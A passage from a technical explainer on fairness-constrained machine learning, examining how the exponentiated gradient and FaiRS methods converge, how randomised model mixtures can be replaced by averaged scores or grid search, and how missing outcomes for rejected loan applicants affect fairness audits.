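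Fairlearn's algorithm, which minimises error under a limit on disparity, runs for at most 50 rounds by default. A demonstration notebook for AIF360, a fairness toolkit that wraps Fairlearn's code, shows a run that needed fewer. It trains a logistic regression on the Adult data set of US incomes, with equalized odds as the constraint for both sex and race. The run called the base learner 29 times, which probably means no more than 15 rounds, since the gap test also calls the learner. (The notebook labels the 50 as a limit on calls, but it is a limit on rounds.) Because the run ended well before the limit, it must have passed its gap test. With Fairlearn's default multiplier cap of 100 and a gap threshold of 0.002, the theorem's bound is tens of billions of rounds. Accuracy on the test data fell from 84.6 to 83.4 per cent. The average difference in true and false positive rates fell from 0.093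 to 0.024 between the sexes and from 0.068 to 0.025 between white and non-white people. These results come from one run on one split of the data.

### What makes practical runs short

The most useful shortcut is to stop giving every round equal weight. Once the algorithm has trained models $h_1,\dots,h_t$, it can ask for the best mixture of them directly:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s} p_s\,\text{disparity}(h_s)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \sum_s p_s\,\text{loss}(h_s)\le\epsilon,\quad \sum_s p_s=1,\quad p_s\ge 0.$$

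This is a linear programme with one variable per trained model, so it is quick to solve and needs no further training. Its solution also includes a multiplier for the loss limit.

The example of the ten applicants shows how many rounds this can save. That run trained the accurate rule (error 0, disparity 0.4) in its first two rounds and the extreme rule (error 0.7, disparity −1) in the third. The linear programme then gives the extreme rule a weight of 1/14, which brings the error to exactly 0.05 and the disparity to 0.3, the best attainable. It returns a multiplier of $1.4/0.7=2$, at which both rules have a Lagrangian of 0.3 and no other rule has a lower one. The duality gap is therefore zero, and the run can stop at round 3. The plain average took 14 rounds to reach the same mixture and would never have passed a gap test with a threshold of 0.01.

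The linear programme can only recombine models that the algorithm has already trained, so the exponentiated gradient updates are still needed to change the multiplier and make the learner produce new ones. In a forked copy of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, from about version 0.5, every round after the first computes both the plain average and the linear programme's mixture, measures the duality gap of each and keeps the one with the smaller gap. The current documentation still lists this step as on by default. Coston and colleagues instead solved a linear programme once, at the end of the run, which improves the final mixture but can't shorten the run.

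Fairlearn also starts with a much higher learning rate than the one that guarantees convergence. The initial rate is $2/B$, while the guarantee requires about $\nu/(2B)$, so at $\nu=0.004$ the code starts about a thousand times higher. It checks at widening intervals whether the gap of the plain averages has fallen enough since the last check, and reduces the rate if it hasn't. A high rate can keep the gap from closing, as it did for the ten applicants, so starting with a high rate and then reducing it is a sensible compromise.

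The last shortcut is to set the gap threshold $\nu$ automatically. Unless the user chooses a value, Fairlearn makes $\nu$ proportional to the standard error of the first model's error rate. With a 15 per cent error rate and 10,000 records, that standard error is 0.0036. As in the theorems, the threshold shrinks as the number of records grows.

The code returns the mixture with the smallest gap it has seen, even if that gap is above the threshold $\nu$. Users should therefore compare this gap, stored as `best_gap_`, with $\nu$ before relying on the result. According to the documentation, the error differs from the optimum by at most twice `best_gap_`, and the constraint violation is at most twice the sum of `best_gap_` and the parameter `eps`. With `eps` at its default of 0.01 and a `best_gap_` of 0.05, the violation can be up to 0.12, which may be as large as the original disparity.

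### Stopping at the wrong moment

Without the linear programme, the quality of a capped run depends partly on where in its cycle it stops. In the ten-applicant example with a learning rate of 20, the extreme rule appears in rounds 3, 17, 31 and 45. A cap of 50 rounds would include it four times, giving an average error of 0.056, above the limit of 0.05. Stopping at round 44 would give an error of 0.048. By round 500 the effect has almost disappeared, with an error of 0.0504 and a disparity of 0.299.

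A learning rate that is too low leaves the multiplier close to its starting value of $B/2$. If that value is high, the learner keeps producing accurate models with much the same disparity, and the run reaches its cap without trying the models it needs. The linear programme cannot fix this because those models are not in the pool. The Alan Turing Institute's guide to the method, *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, lists slow convergence, sensitivity to the learning rate and tolerance, and the computation required for repeated retraining as limitations.

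Coston and colleagues may have run into something similar when they ran Fairlearn for comparison on lending data. They tried both its exponentiated gradient algorithm and its grid search, but reported only the grid search because it produced a wider range of trade-offs.

A capped run can still be useful. If the mixture's measured loss is within the tolerance, it is a good model on the training data and its measured disparity is accurate for that data, but the user lacks evidence that no better model exists. A poor result on new data can also come from generalisation error rather than a failure to converge, and checking the training data helps to distinguish them. In the lending experiment, one FaiRS model had a larger disparity than its benchmark on held-out applicants. Coston and colleagues checked the funded applicants in the training data, found that the FaiRS model had the smaller disparity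 there, and attributed the reversal to generalisation error.

### When the learner misses the best response

The gap test of Agarwal and colleagues relies on the base learner to find $\underline{L}$, the lowest Lagrangian value against the average multiplier. Suppose the learner returns a model $\hat h$ that falls short by $\kappa$:

$$L(\hat h,\hat\lambda)=\underline{L}+\kappa.$$

The algorithm then computes the model player's possible gain as

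$$L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)-L(\hat h,\hat\lambda)=\bigl(L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)-\underline{L}\bigr)-\kappa,$$

which is too small by exactly $\kappa$. A computed gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the true gap is at most $0.01+\kappa$, and the user doesn't know $\kappa$.

The error can be very large. In the ten-applicant example, suppose the learner returns the accurate rule whatever the costs are. The loss is then below the tolerance in every round, so the multiplier falls towards zero. The learner never finds an improvement, so the model player's computed gain is always zero. The multiplier player's gain is 0.05 times the average multiplier, and with a learning rate of 20 it falls below 0.01 after 49 rounds. The algorithm then stops and reports success with a disparity of 0.4, although 0.3 is attainable. At that point, the average multiplier is about 0.2, and a learner that could find the extreme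 rule would have lowered the Lagrangian by 1.26.

Ordinary learners fail less severely. Logistic regression minimises a smooth substitute for weighted error, and this substitute heavily penalises records far on the wrong side of the boundary. Logistic regression may therefore move the boundary to reduce that penalty, even if the weighted error goes up.

The least-squares shortcut that Coston and colleagues used is another source of error, and for squared loss it is possible to work out its size. In the earlier example with two equal groups, a multiplier of 20 and a true default risk of 0.30, the shortcut's scores were off by 0.07 in group 1 and 0.03 in group 0. With half the squared difference as the loss, moving a score away from its best value by $d$ raises the Lagrangian by $\lambda d^2/2$ for that person. If everyone had this risk,

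$$\kappa=\tfrac12\cdot10\,(0.07)^2+\tfrac12\cdot10\,(0.03)^2=0.029.$$

An error of this size would be larger than the gap threshold of 0.017 in the COMPAS audit, and it wouldn't show up in the computed gap.

One practical check is to train several other learners on the data reweighted by the final average multiplier, perhaps with more random starts or a slower, more exact solver. If any of them finds a model in the class with a lower Lagrangian, the true gap is larger than the reported one by at least the difference. If none does, that is reassuring but doesn't prove the search has converged.

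### What the COMPAS losses suggest

The run with the poor learner had a warning sign. The lender allowed an error of 0.05 and the final model had an error of 0, so the search left the whole tolerance unused. At an exact saddle point,

$$\lambda^*\,\bigl(\text{loss}(Q^*)-\epsilon\bigr)=0.$$

If the loss is strictly below the limit, the multiplier must be zero. The limit then doesn't affect the solution, so $Q^*$ is the least disparate mixture in the entire class, including the inaccurate models.

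A search can find the optimum and still appear to leave some of the accuracy tolerance unused. When the aim is to minimise absolute disparity, the search may reach zero disparity before using all the tolerance. The model class may also be so narrow that its least disparate model happens to be accurate. And sampling error can make a limit that binds on the training data look slack on the test data. Otherwise, unused tolerance suggests that the search missed the optimum.

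The method appears to have missed the optimum on the COMPAS data. COMPAS has a loss of 0.102, so a 1 per cent tolerance puts the limit near 0.103, but the model with the highest statistical parity disparity had a test loss of only 0.067. The actual limit applied to the training data, but that was a random half of the same records. The difference of 0.036 is more than ten times the standard error of either loss. The other two searches for the highest disparity also ended well below the limit, with losses of 0.085 and 0.073.

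In this class of models, the best mixture should use the whole tolerance. Take any logistic model with a positive disparity, choose a cut-off $t$, and replace each score with 1 if it is at least $t$ and 0 otherwise. The average disparity of these rules over all cut-offs between 0 and 1 equals the disparity of the original scores. At very low cut-offs everyone gets a 1 and the disparity is zero, so at some other cut-off it must be higher than the original. A logistic model with steep enough coefficients can approximate that rule arbitrarily closely, so the class contains a more disparate model. If any tolerance remains, mixing in a little of that model raises the disparity without breaking the limit. The argument fails only if something, such as regularisation, keeps the coefficients small.

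There are at least two possible explanations. The first is the cap on rounds, which all three searches seem to have reached. The multiplier started at about 30, and a model with a loss 0.036 under the limit lowers the score $\theta$ by $0.036\eta$ per round, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Bringing the multiplier down to 3 would therefore take about 82 rounds at $\eta = 1$ but about 820 at $\eta = 0.1$. The second is that the least-squares shortcut failed to find the more disparate models even when the multiplier was low enough. Coston and colleagues finished with a linear programme over all the models found, so unused tolerance in the training data would mean that the most disparate model in the pool was within the limit and that the search never trained a more disparate model that exceeded it.

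The loss of 0.067 is also surprising because it is a third lower than that of COMPAS. Coston and colleagues justify their choice of features with earlier research in which simple models of age and criminal history performed about as well as COMPAS. If the figure is right, the limit of 0.103 is more than 50 per cent above the loss of a model in the class, so the set of good models is much broader than "within 1 per cent of COMPAS" suggests.

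The searches for the lowest disparity left less room for improvement. For balance for the negative class, the lowest disparity found was 0.044, at a test loss of 0.094. The model class also contains a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5, which has no disparity and a rescaled logistic loss, the measure used in the audit, of 0.138. Using it about 20 per cent of the time would raise the loss to 0.103 and lower the disparity to 0.035. This is weaker evidence of a missed optimum, because the standard errors are 0.004 for the loss and 0.005 for the disparity. When Coston and colleagues repeated the exercise with age groups instead of race, all six models had test losses between 0.093 and 0.098.

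An unfinished search makes the range of disparities look narrower than it is. The audit's finding that good models exist with less disparity than COMPAS still holds, because the search produced such models. But its other main finding, that COMPAS has more disparity than any good model in the class (0.194 against a maximum of 0.120 for statistical parity), depends on having found the true maximum. If the class contained a model with a disparity of 0.30 and a loss of 0.15, using it 43 per cent of the time and the reported model otherwise would stay within the loss limit and give a disparity of about 0.198, more than that of COMPAS. Rerunning the searches with more rounds and an exact learner would settle whether COMPAS exceeds the true maximum.

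### A larger test in 2026

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* extends the 2018 method to outcomes with more than two classes, and its algorithm can impose statistical parity and equalized odds together. The paper tests the algorithm with ten-fold cross-validation on ten data sets, seven with more than two classes and three with two, ranging from 1,000 to about 31,000 records. The main experiments use logistic regression as the base learner, a learning rate parameter of 2 and a multiplier cap of 20.

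On a MacBook Pro with an M3 chip, training took about 10 seconds on average with either fairness constraint alone and about 6 seconds with both, compared with about 2 seconds for plain logistic regression. If a reweighted fit takes as long as an ordinary one, each run had time for only three to five fits, which is very few. Oddly, training with both was faster than with either alone, even though it involves the most constraints. With two groups and five classes, statistical parity needs 20 constraints, equalized odds 100 and the combination 120.

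Short runs were enough to improve fairness. On the data sets with several classes, at least one version of the algorithm beat plain logistic regression on both fairness and F1 score (a measure of predictive performance) in 90.5 per cent of the comparisons. On the three data sets with two classes, plain logistic regression always had the highest F1 score, so improving fairness reduced predictive performance somewhat. Training for one kind of fairness could also make another worse. On the Adult data, the statistical parity version increased the gaps in error rates.

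The paper also varies the learning rate parameter from 1 to 10 and the parameter that sets the multiplier cap, and measures a combined score for accuracy and fairness. The score was stable on most data sets and varied most on the two with the most classes. This is more encouraging than the Turing Institute's warning, but a stable score doesn't show that the runs reached the optimum, because they could all have stopped at similar distances from it.

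The paper's convergence theorem allows for an inexact learner by adding the learner's error, $\tau$, to the bound on the gap, as with $\kappa$ above. The printed stopping rule has two errors. It maximizes the Lagrangian over models when it should minimize it, and it omits the multiplier player's possible gain. The omission matters because a mixture can be the best response to the current multipliers and still violate a constraint. The paper's code extends Fairlearn's, which tests both players' possible gains.

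The choice of base learner also affected the results. With XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining error, the exponentiated gradient versions did better than DEMV, a rival method that changes the training data, but DEMV did best with random forests. The paper suggests that XGBoost's gradual updates let the model reflect the changing weights, whereas in a random forest the changes act more like noise. It didn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the concern about inexact best responses.

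### Neural networks

Neural networks make the best response harder to find. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent may settle in a local minimum, and there is usually no practical way to tell how far that is from the global one. Retraining a large network from scratch in every round also takes a lot of compute. A common alternative is to update the network and the multipliers together, with one small gradient step each. But the convergence proof assumes that the model player gives a near-best response in every round, and a network that has taken one gradient step may be far from that.

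Constraints on decisions create another difficulty. A small change in a network's weights usually leaves every approval and refusal unchanged, so the gradient of the approval rate is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore replace the rate with a smooth substitute, such as the average score. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg showed that a model can satisfy such a relaxed constraint and still be surprisingly unfair. FaiRS avoids the substitution if the lender cares about average scores themselves and uses a smooth loss. But if the lender then applies a cut-off to the scores, the gap in average scores is itself a substitute for the gap in approvals.

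Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2019) proposed a partial solution in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, which they called the proxy-Lagrangian. Let $g_k$ be the true violation of constraint $k$ and $\tilde g_k$ a smooth substitute for it. The two players then have different objectives:

$$\text{model player: }\ \min_{h}\ \text{objective}(h)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\tilde g_k(h),\qquad \text{multiplier player: }\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_k\lambda_k\,g_k(h).$$

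The network trains on the smooth version, which has useful gradients, but the multipliers respond to the actual count of decisions. If the smooth version understates a violation, its multiplier keeps rising until the true constraint holds.

With the proxy-Lagrangian, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss, so the saddle-point argument doesn't apply. Cotter and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, under which the resulting mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, but they compare its objective only with that of models that satisfy the smooth ones. If the smooth constraints are too strict, they may exclude a much better model from that comparison. For non-convex problems, the theorem still assumes a learner that can come close to the global minimum. The proxy-Lagrangian therefore handles constraints that change in jumps, but not inexact best responses.

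### Many groups at once

Signed FaiRS has one multiplier, but a regulator might want to protect every combination of race, sex, age band and disability, which can produce a very large number of constraints. *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) argues that keeping a separate multiplier for each constraint may then be impractical. It proposes training a second model to predict each constraint's multiplier from features of that constraint, so that similar groups share information.

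Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2019) studied convergence in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. Their algorithm is also a game between a model player and an auditor, but the auditor searches a very large collection of overlapping subgroups for the one the model treats worst. The algorithm generally converged quickly on four real data sets, using fast heuristics in place of exact learners. They also found that models trained with the 2018 method to be fair on each protected attribute separately could still be substantially unfair to subgroups defined by several attributes together. A small duality gap does not rule this out, because it only covers the constraints the user specified.

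## Can a randomised answer be used, or replaced by a single model?

The search trains one model in each round and returns a random choice among these models. A lender that needs risk scores can usually replace the random choice with a single averaged score, without increasing disparity or loss. For yes-or-no decisions there is no exact replacement, but a linear programme can reduce the number of models to two, and a grid search can find a single model that may do almost as well.

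### What the draw means for lenders and applicants

A run of 500 rounds gives a lottery over up to 500 models, which Coston and colleagues warn may be hard to describe, be slow to evaluate and take up a lot of storage. The logistic regressions in the COMPAS audit are easy to store because each has only a handful of coefficients. But a neural network can have millions, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, used grid search for a large image classifier because the lottery would have required keeping every intermediate network.

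A randomised decision is hard to explain even when the models are small. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and with a randomised model one of those reasons is a random draw. In the ten-applicant example, the best mixture gives a good borrower in group 0 a one in 14 chance of refusal, and two such borrowers get different answers about 13 per cent of the time.

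Making a fresh draw for each application also lets applicants gain by reapplying. A group 1 applicant whom the accurate rule refuses has a 65 per cent chance of at least one approval in 14 applications. The lender can prevent this by computing the draw from the application file with a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. The same file then always gets the same answer. But a trivial change to the file can change the answer, and people with identical files share one draw, so the actual approval rates may differ from the planned ones. Drawing one model for everybody would be worse, since the lender would have either the accurate rule with its gap of 0.4 or the extreme rule with its 70 per cent error rate.

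A lottery that closes the gap between groups may still be unfair to individuals. One argument for it is that a fixed rule makes its mistakes on the same people every time, while a lottery gives each of them a chance. This argument is strongest for people whose cases are close, and much weaker for the four good borrowers in group 0, whom the accurate rule would always have approved.

### Cutting the lottery to two models

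The linear programme that finds the best weights for the models already trained also reduces the number of models in the lottery, because two are enough. If we plot each model as a point, with its loss on the horizontal axis and its disparity on the vertical axis, the possible mixtures fill the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points. The loss tolerance is a vertical line, and the best mixture is the lowest point of the polygon on or to the left of that line. This point is either a corner, which is a single model, or the place where the line crosses an edge, which is a mixture of the two models at the ends of that edge.

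In the earlier example with three models and a tolerance of 0.206, the relevant edge runs from the benchmark to Model C, and the line crosses it two thirds of the way along. The edge's slope is −18.9, the negative of the saddle-point multiplier. Model B lies just above the edge, so the best mixture doesn't use it.

Cotter and colleagues prove that a problem with $m$ constraints needs at most $m+1$ models. The linear programme has $T$ weights, one for each trained model, and at any corner of its feasible region at least $T$ of its constraints hold exactly. One of these is the requirement that the weights add up to one, and at most $m$ are the problem's own limits. The rest must be requirements that weights not be negative, so at least $T-m-1$ weights are zero, leaving at most $m+1$ models in use. If the loss limit doesn't bind, one model is enough.

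The absolute version of FaiRS has three constraints, but two models are still enough. If no mixture within the tolerance reaches zero disparity, the problem is the same as a signed one. If some mixture does, the zero-disparity mixture with the lowest loss lies on an edge of the polygon.

The reduced lottery can't have a higher disparity than the plain average of all the rounds if that average meets the linear programme's loss limit. Coston and colleagues loosen the limit by $2\nu$ in theory, but in practice they loosened it only enough for a solution to exist. The reduced lottery could therefore have a slightly higher disparity than the average, in return for a lower loss.

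On the COMPAS training data, the two lotteries gave nearly the same ranges of disparity, by race and by age, at tolerances of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Dropping hundreds of models therefore barely changed these ranges. But the comparison covers only the training data, and it can't show whether the search missed better models.

Cotter and colleagues found that reducing the number of models could also lower test error. They trained linear models on the Adult data with four constraints, requiring true positive rates for women, men, Black people and white people to each be at least 95 per cent of the overall rate. The linear programme cut 100 saved models to three, and test error fell from 16.3 to 15.5 per cent with the ordinary Lagrangian and from 14.4 to 14.2 per cent with the proxy version. One likely reason is that the plain average includes poor models from early in training, which the linear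 programme can drop. With the proxy version, the reduced lottery met all four constraints on the training data but fell slightly short on the test data, where the true positive rate for women was 94.4 per cent of the overall rate.

### When one averaged score will do

Suppose the lender wants scores between 0 and 1. Instead of drawing a model, it can compute every model's score for an applicant and take the weighted average:

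$$\bar f(x)=\sum_f Q(f)\,f(x).$$

The disparity is a weighted sum of average scores, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

$$\text{disparity}(\bar f)=\sum_f Q(f)\,\text{disparity}(f)=\text{disparity}(Q).$$

If the loss is a convex function of the score, Jensen's inequality says that the loss at an average score is no higher than the average of the losses:

$$l\bigl(y,\bar f(x)\bigr)\le\sum_f Q(f)\,l\bigl(y,f(x)\bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{loss}(\bar f)\le\text{loss}(Q).$$

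For squared loss, replacing the lottery with the averaged score reduces each person's expected loss by the variance of the scores in the lottery. Suppose one model, with weight 1/3, gives a borrower a default risk of 0.2, and another, with weight 2/3, gives 0.5. The averaged score is 0.4. If the borrower defaults, the expected squared loss is 0.38 with the lottery and 0.36 with the averaged score. If the borrower repays, the losses are 0.18 and 0.16. The difference is 0.02 in both cases, which equals the variance of the scores.

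If the lottery meets the loss tolerance, the averaged score also meets it, with the same disparity and without a random draw. Coston and colleagues used squared loss and a rescaled logistic loss, both of which are convex in the score, so they could have replaced every lottery in their experiments with an averaged score. After the linear programme, they would have needed to average only two models.

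The averaged score may not belong to the original class of models. An average of two logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression, though it is simple to compute. An average of linear regressions is another linear regression, with averaged coefficients, so some single linear model is always at least as good as the best mixture. Cotter and colleagues similarly note that a user can average the parameters directly if the whole problem is convex in them. That doesn't work for logistic regression in FaiRS, because averaging the coefficients changes the average scores and therefore the disparity.

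Averaging can also change a disparity defined as a gap in losses, since it may lower one group's loss more than the other's. Separate upper limits on each group's loss will still be met, because averaging cannot raise either loss.

### Why yes-or-no decisions are different

Averaging yes-or-no predictions gives a fraction, such as 1/14 for a good borrower in group 0. The lender can refuse the borrower with that probability, which is the same lottery as before, or round the fraction to the nearest decision, which is a weighted majority vote. Cotter and colleagues suggest averaging or voting as heuristics for users who can't accept a random classifier.

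With two models, however, the vote always goes to the one with more weight. In the ten-applicant example, that model is the accurate rule, so the disparity rises from 0.3 back to 0.4. In the three-model example, it is Model C, whose loss of 0.209 exceeds the tolerance of 0.206.

The same problem arises when a lender averages scores and then applies a cut-off. Suppose the score is the chance of repayment, the cut-off for approval is 0.5, and the lottery uses two models equally often:

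| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the first model | 0.7 for everyone | 0.7 for half, 0.2 for half |
| Scores from the second model | 0.2 for everyone | the same as from the first |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Approval rate with the lottery | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate after averaging the scores | 0% | 50% |

The gap in average scores stays at zero, but averaging the scores creates a 50-point gap in approvals. A lender that averages scores should therefore measure the disparity again at the cut-off it will use.

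How much the lottery matters depends on how many people the two models disagree about, so it is worth counting them before deciding whether to randomise. At an exact solution, both models are best responses to the same multiplier. If the class is flexible enough to choose each prediction separately, the models can disagree only about people whose risk is exactly at their group's cut-off, where predicting 1 and predicting 0 give the same objective value. When risks vary continuously, hardly anyone is exactly at a cut-off, so either model alone is nearly as good as the mixture. The ten applicants are an extreme case, because seven of them reach the cut-off at the same multiplier. In a more restricted class, the differences in objective value only have to sum to zero over the people the models disagree about, so the lottery can also affect people far from any cut-off.

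### What a lottery does to rankings

Lenders also use scores to rank applicants, and choosing a model at random for each applicant can make the ranking worse even if accuracy hardly changes. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with outcome 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen person with outcome 0, with ties counting as half. Suppose two models both rank everyone perfectly, but all of one model's scores are higher than all of the other's. If the lender picks between them with equal odds for each person, a quarter of the pairs with different outcomes are ranked in the wrong order, and the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. Averaging the two models' scores for each person restores it to 1.

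Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) found a large drop in AUC in practice when they added the 2018 exponentiated gradient method to XGBoost. On 12 tasks from six data sets, AUC fell from 0.803 to about 0.70, while accuracy fell only from 0.780 to about 0.777. The method was one of the rivals tested in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, which is about pretrained networks that make predictions from new tables without retraining.

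Kenfack and colleagues attribute the drop to the randomised ensembles giving up calibrated scores to satisfy the constraint. The constraint is unlikely to be the main cause, because in the runs that constrained equality of opportunity, the gap between groups shrank only from 0.085 to between 0.070 and 0.080, yet the AUC still fell to 0.70. More likely, the ensembles output yes-or-no predictions, or weighted votes of such predictions, which lost most of the ordering of borrowers by risk. The AUC of a yes-or-no prediction is the average of its true positive and true negative rates. A model that catches 55 per cent of defaulters and clears 85 per cent of good borrowers therefore has an AUC of 0.70, however well its underlying scores rank borrowers.

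The AUC was also about the same at every fairness tolerance from 0.01 to 0.90. This doesn't rule out the constraint as the cause, because the disparities hardly changed with the tolerance either. Plain XGBoost had a statistical parity gap of 0.100, already well within a limit of 0.90, yet the constrained version with that limit still reduced the gap to 0.066. The tolerance evidently didn't control the constraint as expected. If the explanation about lost scores is right, averaging the models' underlying scores would recover much of the ranking.

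### Grid search over multipliers

For users who prefer a single model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search. The user trains one model at each of a range of multipliers, measures every model's loss and disparity, and keeps the least disparate one within the loss tolerance. This avoids the random draw, and the models can be trained in parallel. In FaiRS the grid needs only one dimension, even for absolute disparity, because the best response depends only on the ratio of $\lambda_+-\lambda_-$ to $\lambda_{\text{cost}}$. But a grid can return only the corners of the polygon, not the points along its edges.

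In the 2018 experiments, grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results closely matched those of exponentiated gradient, probably because the benefit of mixing models was small compared with sampling error.

On the lending data, Coston and colleagues ran Fairlearn's grid search with 41 multipliers, which produced 41 models spread along the trade-off curve. Each run of exponentiated gradient produces only one mixture, for one tolerance. The grid search therefore gave a wider range of trade-offs, but that doesn't mean it found a less disparate model than exponentiated gradient at any given loss.

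A single model can still overfit. Deng and colleagues used grid search to train a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, constrained by equalized odds between men and women. At a tolerance of 0.01, the violation was 6.7 per cent on the training data and 20.3 per cent on the test data. Their modified loss, which keeps the decision boundary further from smaller subgroups, reduced the test violation to 2.8 per cent, although they chose the best settings by test results.

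Grid search becomes impractical with more than a few groups. Under statistical parity, the adjustments to the groups' costs must cancel when weighted by group size, so $k$ groups need a grid with $k-1$ dimensions. Equalized odds needs $k-1$ dimensions for each true outcome. Agarwal and colleagues divided the Adult data into four groups by sex and race, which would require a grid with three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds. With 41 points in each dimension, statistical parity would take 68,921 training runs and equalized odds about 4.75 billion. For exponentiated gradient under statistical parity, going from two groups to four raises the theoretical limit on the number of rounds by only about 37 per cent if nothing else changes.

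## What if outcomes are known only for people who were approved?

The search described so far requires the outcome of every case. But a lender learns whether someone defaults only if it approves the application and the applicant takes the loan, which is known as the selective labels problem. The missing outcomes matter because the loss limit and many disparities depend on outcomes, and the lender will use the new model on all applicants, including the kinds of people it used to reject. Coston and colleagues therefore estimate the missing outcomes and measure loss and disparity over all applicants.

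### How approval distorts loss and disparity

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. Some have strong files, with a default risk of 0.1, and the rest have weak files, with a risk of 0.4. Group 0 has 800 strong files and 200 weak ones, while group 1 has 400 strong and 600 weak. The lender approved 90 per cent of strong files and 10 per cent of weak files, whichever group they came from. A model that scores every file at its true risk would look like this, with half the squared difference as the loss:

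| | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Gap in average score | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| Gap among people who repay, or would have | 0.107 | 0.025 |

Loss and disparity both look lower among approved applicants than among all applicants because the lender rejected most of the weak applications, which are harder to predict and more common in group 1.

A search that uses only approved applicants will also give little weight to errors on weak files. Giving everyone a score of 0.1 closes the gap. Only 7 per cent of approved applicants have weak files, so the loss among approved applicants rises by about 6 per cent, which a 10 per cent tolerance would allow. Among all applicants, the loss rises by 24 per cent.

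Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed that such a search can perpetuate the old lender's prejudice. Suppose the lender was stricter with one group, so the people it approved from that group are unusually safe borrowers. A developer sets a cut-off for each group so that 80 per cent of the approved good borrowers in each would pass. If those cut-offs pass 75 per cent of all good borrowers in the favoured group but only 60 per cent in the other, a 15-point gap remains. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, cut-offs derived from approved applicants were always harsher on the disadvantaged group than they needed to be. The simulation already used the best possible score, so a more accurate model would not have helped.

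### Two assumptions that make a correction possible

Let $D=1$ if an application was funded and $D=0$ otherwise. Coston and colleagues assume that

$$D\perp Y\mid X\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}(D=1\mid X=x)>0.$$

The first assumption is that funding decisions depend only on recorded features, apart from chance or factors unrelated to default. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of applicant has some chance of funding. (The paper prints this condition as a probability greater than 1, which is impossible.) Together they allow the developer to learn everyone's risk from funded applicants:

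$$\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,D=1].$$

In the example, we would expect 32 of the 80 approved people with weak files to default, which gives the right risk of 0.4 for the 720 people with weak files whom the lender rejected. But with only 80 loans, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.055, and any error in it applies to all 720 rejected people.

In practice, satisfying one assumption tends to make the other harder to satisfy. A lender that applies a strict cut-off to a recorded score satisfies the first but violates the second, positivity, because it has no repayment data for anyone below the cut-off. Loan officers who use their own judgement make positivity more plausible, but they may rely on unrecorded information. If they were harsher on one group, the first assumption generally requires group membership to be among the recorded features, unless it does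 not help predict risk once the other features are known.

### Three ways to treat the missing outcomes

The simplest treatment is to drop every unfunded applicant and run the search on the rest. Lenders call this "known good-bad". The other two treatments keep every applicant and start by using the funded ones to fit an outcome model $\hat\mu$, which predicts default from an applicant's features.

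In reject inference by extrapolation (RIE), the developer

1. fits $\hat\mu$ on funded applicants,
2. keeps the real outcome of each funded applicant and gives each unfunded applicant the estimated risk $\hat\mu(X)$, and
3. runs the search on the combined data.

Interpolation and extrapolation (IE) differs only in the second step, where the developer replaces everyone's outcome with $\hat\mu(X)$, including the outcomes of people who did get loans. With an accurate outcome model, the example produces these training outcomes:

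| Applicant | Known cases only | RIE | IE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, weak file, defaulted | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Funded, strong file, repaid | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Not funded, weak file | dropped | 0.4 | 0.4 |

IE removes the random noise in individual outcomes, but any mistake in $\hat\mu$ affects the whole data set, whereas with RIE it affects only unfunded applicants. Both methods need the features of the people who were turned down. The COMPAS data don't include defendants who stayed in jail, so Coston and colleagues could not apply either method in that audit and did not correct for the selection.

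Reject inference has a mixed record in credit scoring. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) compares models trained on accepted applicants with an ideal model that also uses the outcomes of rejected ones. On synthetic data, its correction recovered more than 22 per cent of the performance lost to the missing outcomes, so most of the loss remained. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. It argues that these data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that such methods can raise accuracy over a cycle of retraining while recall collapses, where recall is the share of actual positives the model identifies.

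Retraining adds a difficulty because each new model determines whose outcomes the lender sees next. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness in this setting. It splits true fairness into the fairness measured from the available labels and the bias from predicting the missing ones, and uses the predictor's confidence to limit that bias. In partly simulated environments, its reinforcement learning method did about as well as one that had access to every true label. FaiRS searches once on a fixed data set and doesn't account for this feedback.

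### The search with estimated risks

With estimated risks in place of outcomes, the cost of person $i$'s score reaching threshold $z$ becomes

$$C_{i,z}=s_i+\lambda\,c\bigl(\hat\mu(X_i),z\bigr).$$

For half the squared difference, the cost $z-y$ becomes $z-\hat\mu$. If someone's risk is 0.4, the cost has a 40 per cent chance of being $z-1$ and a 60 per cent chance of being $z$, so the expected cost is $z-0.4$. True risks therefore give the right expected training costs for this loss.

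Statistical parity needs no outcomes, so its fairness term $s_i$ stays the same. Balance for the negative class compares people who would repay, and nobody knows who they are among the rejected. The solution is to count each person in proportion to the chance of repaying:

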